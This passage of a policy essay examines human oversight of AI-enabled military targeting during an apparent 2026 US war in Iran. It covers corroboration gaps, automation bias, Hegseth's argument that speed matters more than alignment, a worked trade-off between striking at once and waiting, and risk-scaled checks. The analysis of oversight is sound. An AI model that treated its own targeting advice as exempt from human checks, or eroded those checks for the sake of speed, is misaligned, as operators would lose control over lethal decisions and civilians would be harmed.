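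Corroboration after strikes has also weakened. The Intercept (2026) reports that in May the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The military had stopped funding a civilian-harm database that could have helped. The loss was perhaps smaller than it sounds, because the inspector general found the database was still unusable in testing. The commander's claim is hard to accept, because anyone can buy satellite images.

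A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security notes concerns about the office's political independence after the previous inspector general was dismissed, but also says that many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. This is some corroboration, though the inspectors had interviewed CIVIC.

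Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on deference support their warning, since people who could approve or reject a machine's advice often accepted it when it was wrong.

A more direct audit would not be difficult, because target folders already exist and staff are supposed to cite their sources in them. Inspectors could draw 100 folders at random and count how many cite a source outside the software's inputs. If 30 cited none, the share of all folders without an outside source would probably be between about 20% and 40%, which is precise enough to show whether there is a problem.

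### The argument over speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to the United States than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not quite do what their users intend. He was complaining about committees that take months or years, so his argument supports buying and fielding software faster. It does not imply that an officer should skip a twenty-minute check on a target.

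For some targets, though, twenty minutes is too long. Suppose software flags 100 objects as mobile missile launchers, and 80 of them are. A second source takes twenty minutes to arrive, confirms 90% of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of the other objects. In that time, 40% of the real launchers fire or drive away.

| | Launchers hit | Wrong objects hit |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 80 | 20 |
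| Wait, if the launchers can move | 43 | 2 |
| Wait, if the targets are fixed | 72 | 2 |

Waiting prevents strikes on 18 wrong objects but lets 37 more launchers escape. If each of those launchers went on to kill as many people as a mistaken strike would, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. With fixed targets, waiting means missing only eight, and the staff can look at those again the next day. How long a target will stay in place should therefore count as much as how bad a mistake would be.

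A War on the Rocks essay argues more generally that armed forces cannot keep their present oversight while using AI at full speed. It treats the 86 seconds between strikes in Iran as the time available for each decision, which is true only if one team makes every decision in turn. Fifty teams working in parallel would have about 72 minutes per decision. The essay is right that reviews designed for a slower war won't simply scale up, but the 86-second figure makes checking look less feasible than it is.

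One option is to scale the checks to the risk. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance, based on the risk, when and where staff may use a decision-support system, and that operators in lethal operations pass an examination. The 2016 targeting instruction already reserves vetting for riskier targets.

The risk category depends on the same information that the checks are meant to test. Staff who believe that a school is a naval building may put it in the low-risk group and give it fewer checks. Scaling checks to risk would work better if the category depended on facts that don't come from the target's label, such as how close the nearest homes are and how old the latest picture is. If nobody had compared a building's record with a new image for five years, the building would then get a closer look, whatever its label.

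Scaling also requires knowing how often the software is wrong, and in what conditions. Without measuring a detector's errors in the local terrain, a staff can only guess which checks are safe to drop. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. If so, the unfilled posts are likely to slow the scaling that Hegseth wants to speed up.

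Analysts can also check records of bridges, depots and headquarters before a crisis, because these sites stay in place for years. Comparing 5,000 such records with recent images once a year, at half an hour each, would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one analyst's work. A large armed force could spare that time, but the checks would catch only changes visible from above, and they would help little with a launcher that appears on the second day of a war.

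A War on the Rocks essay argues that governments should settle in advance which judgements must stay human, and should use AI to challenge proposed targets during an operation. A model could quickly flag an old record or a target near a shrine. It would be less useful against a false report that it had also read, and questioning the model could take up the time it was meant to save. The essay also says investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system chose a target, just as they worked out what analysts had seen and assumed in the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021.
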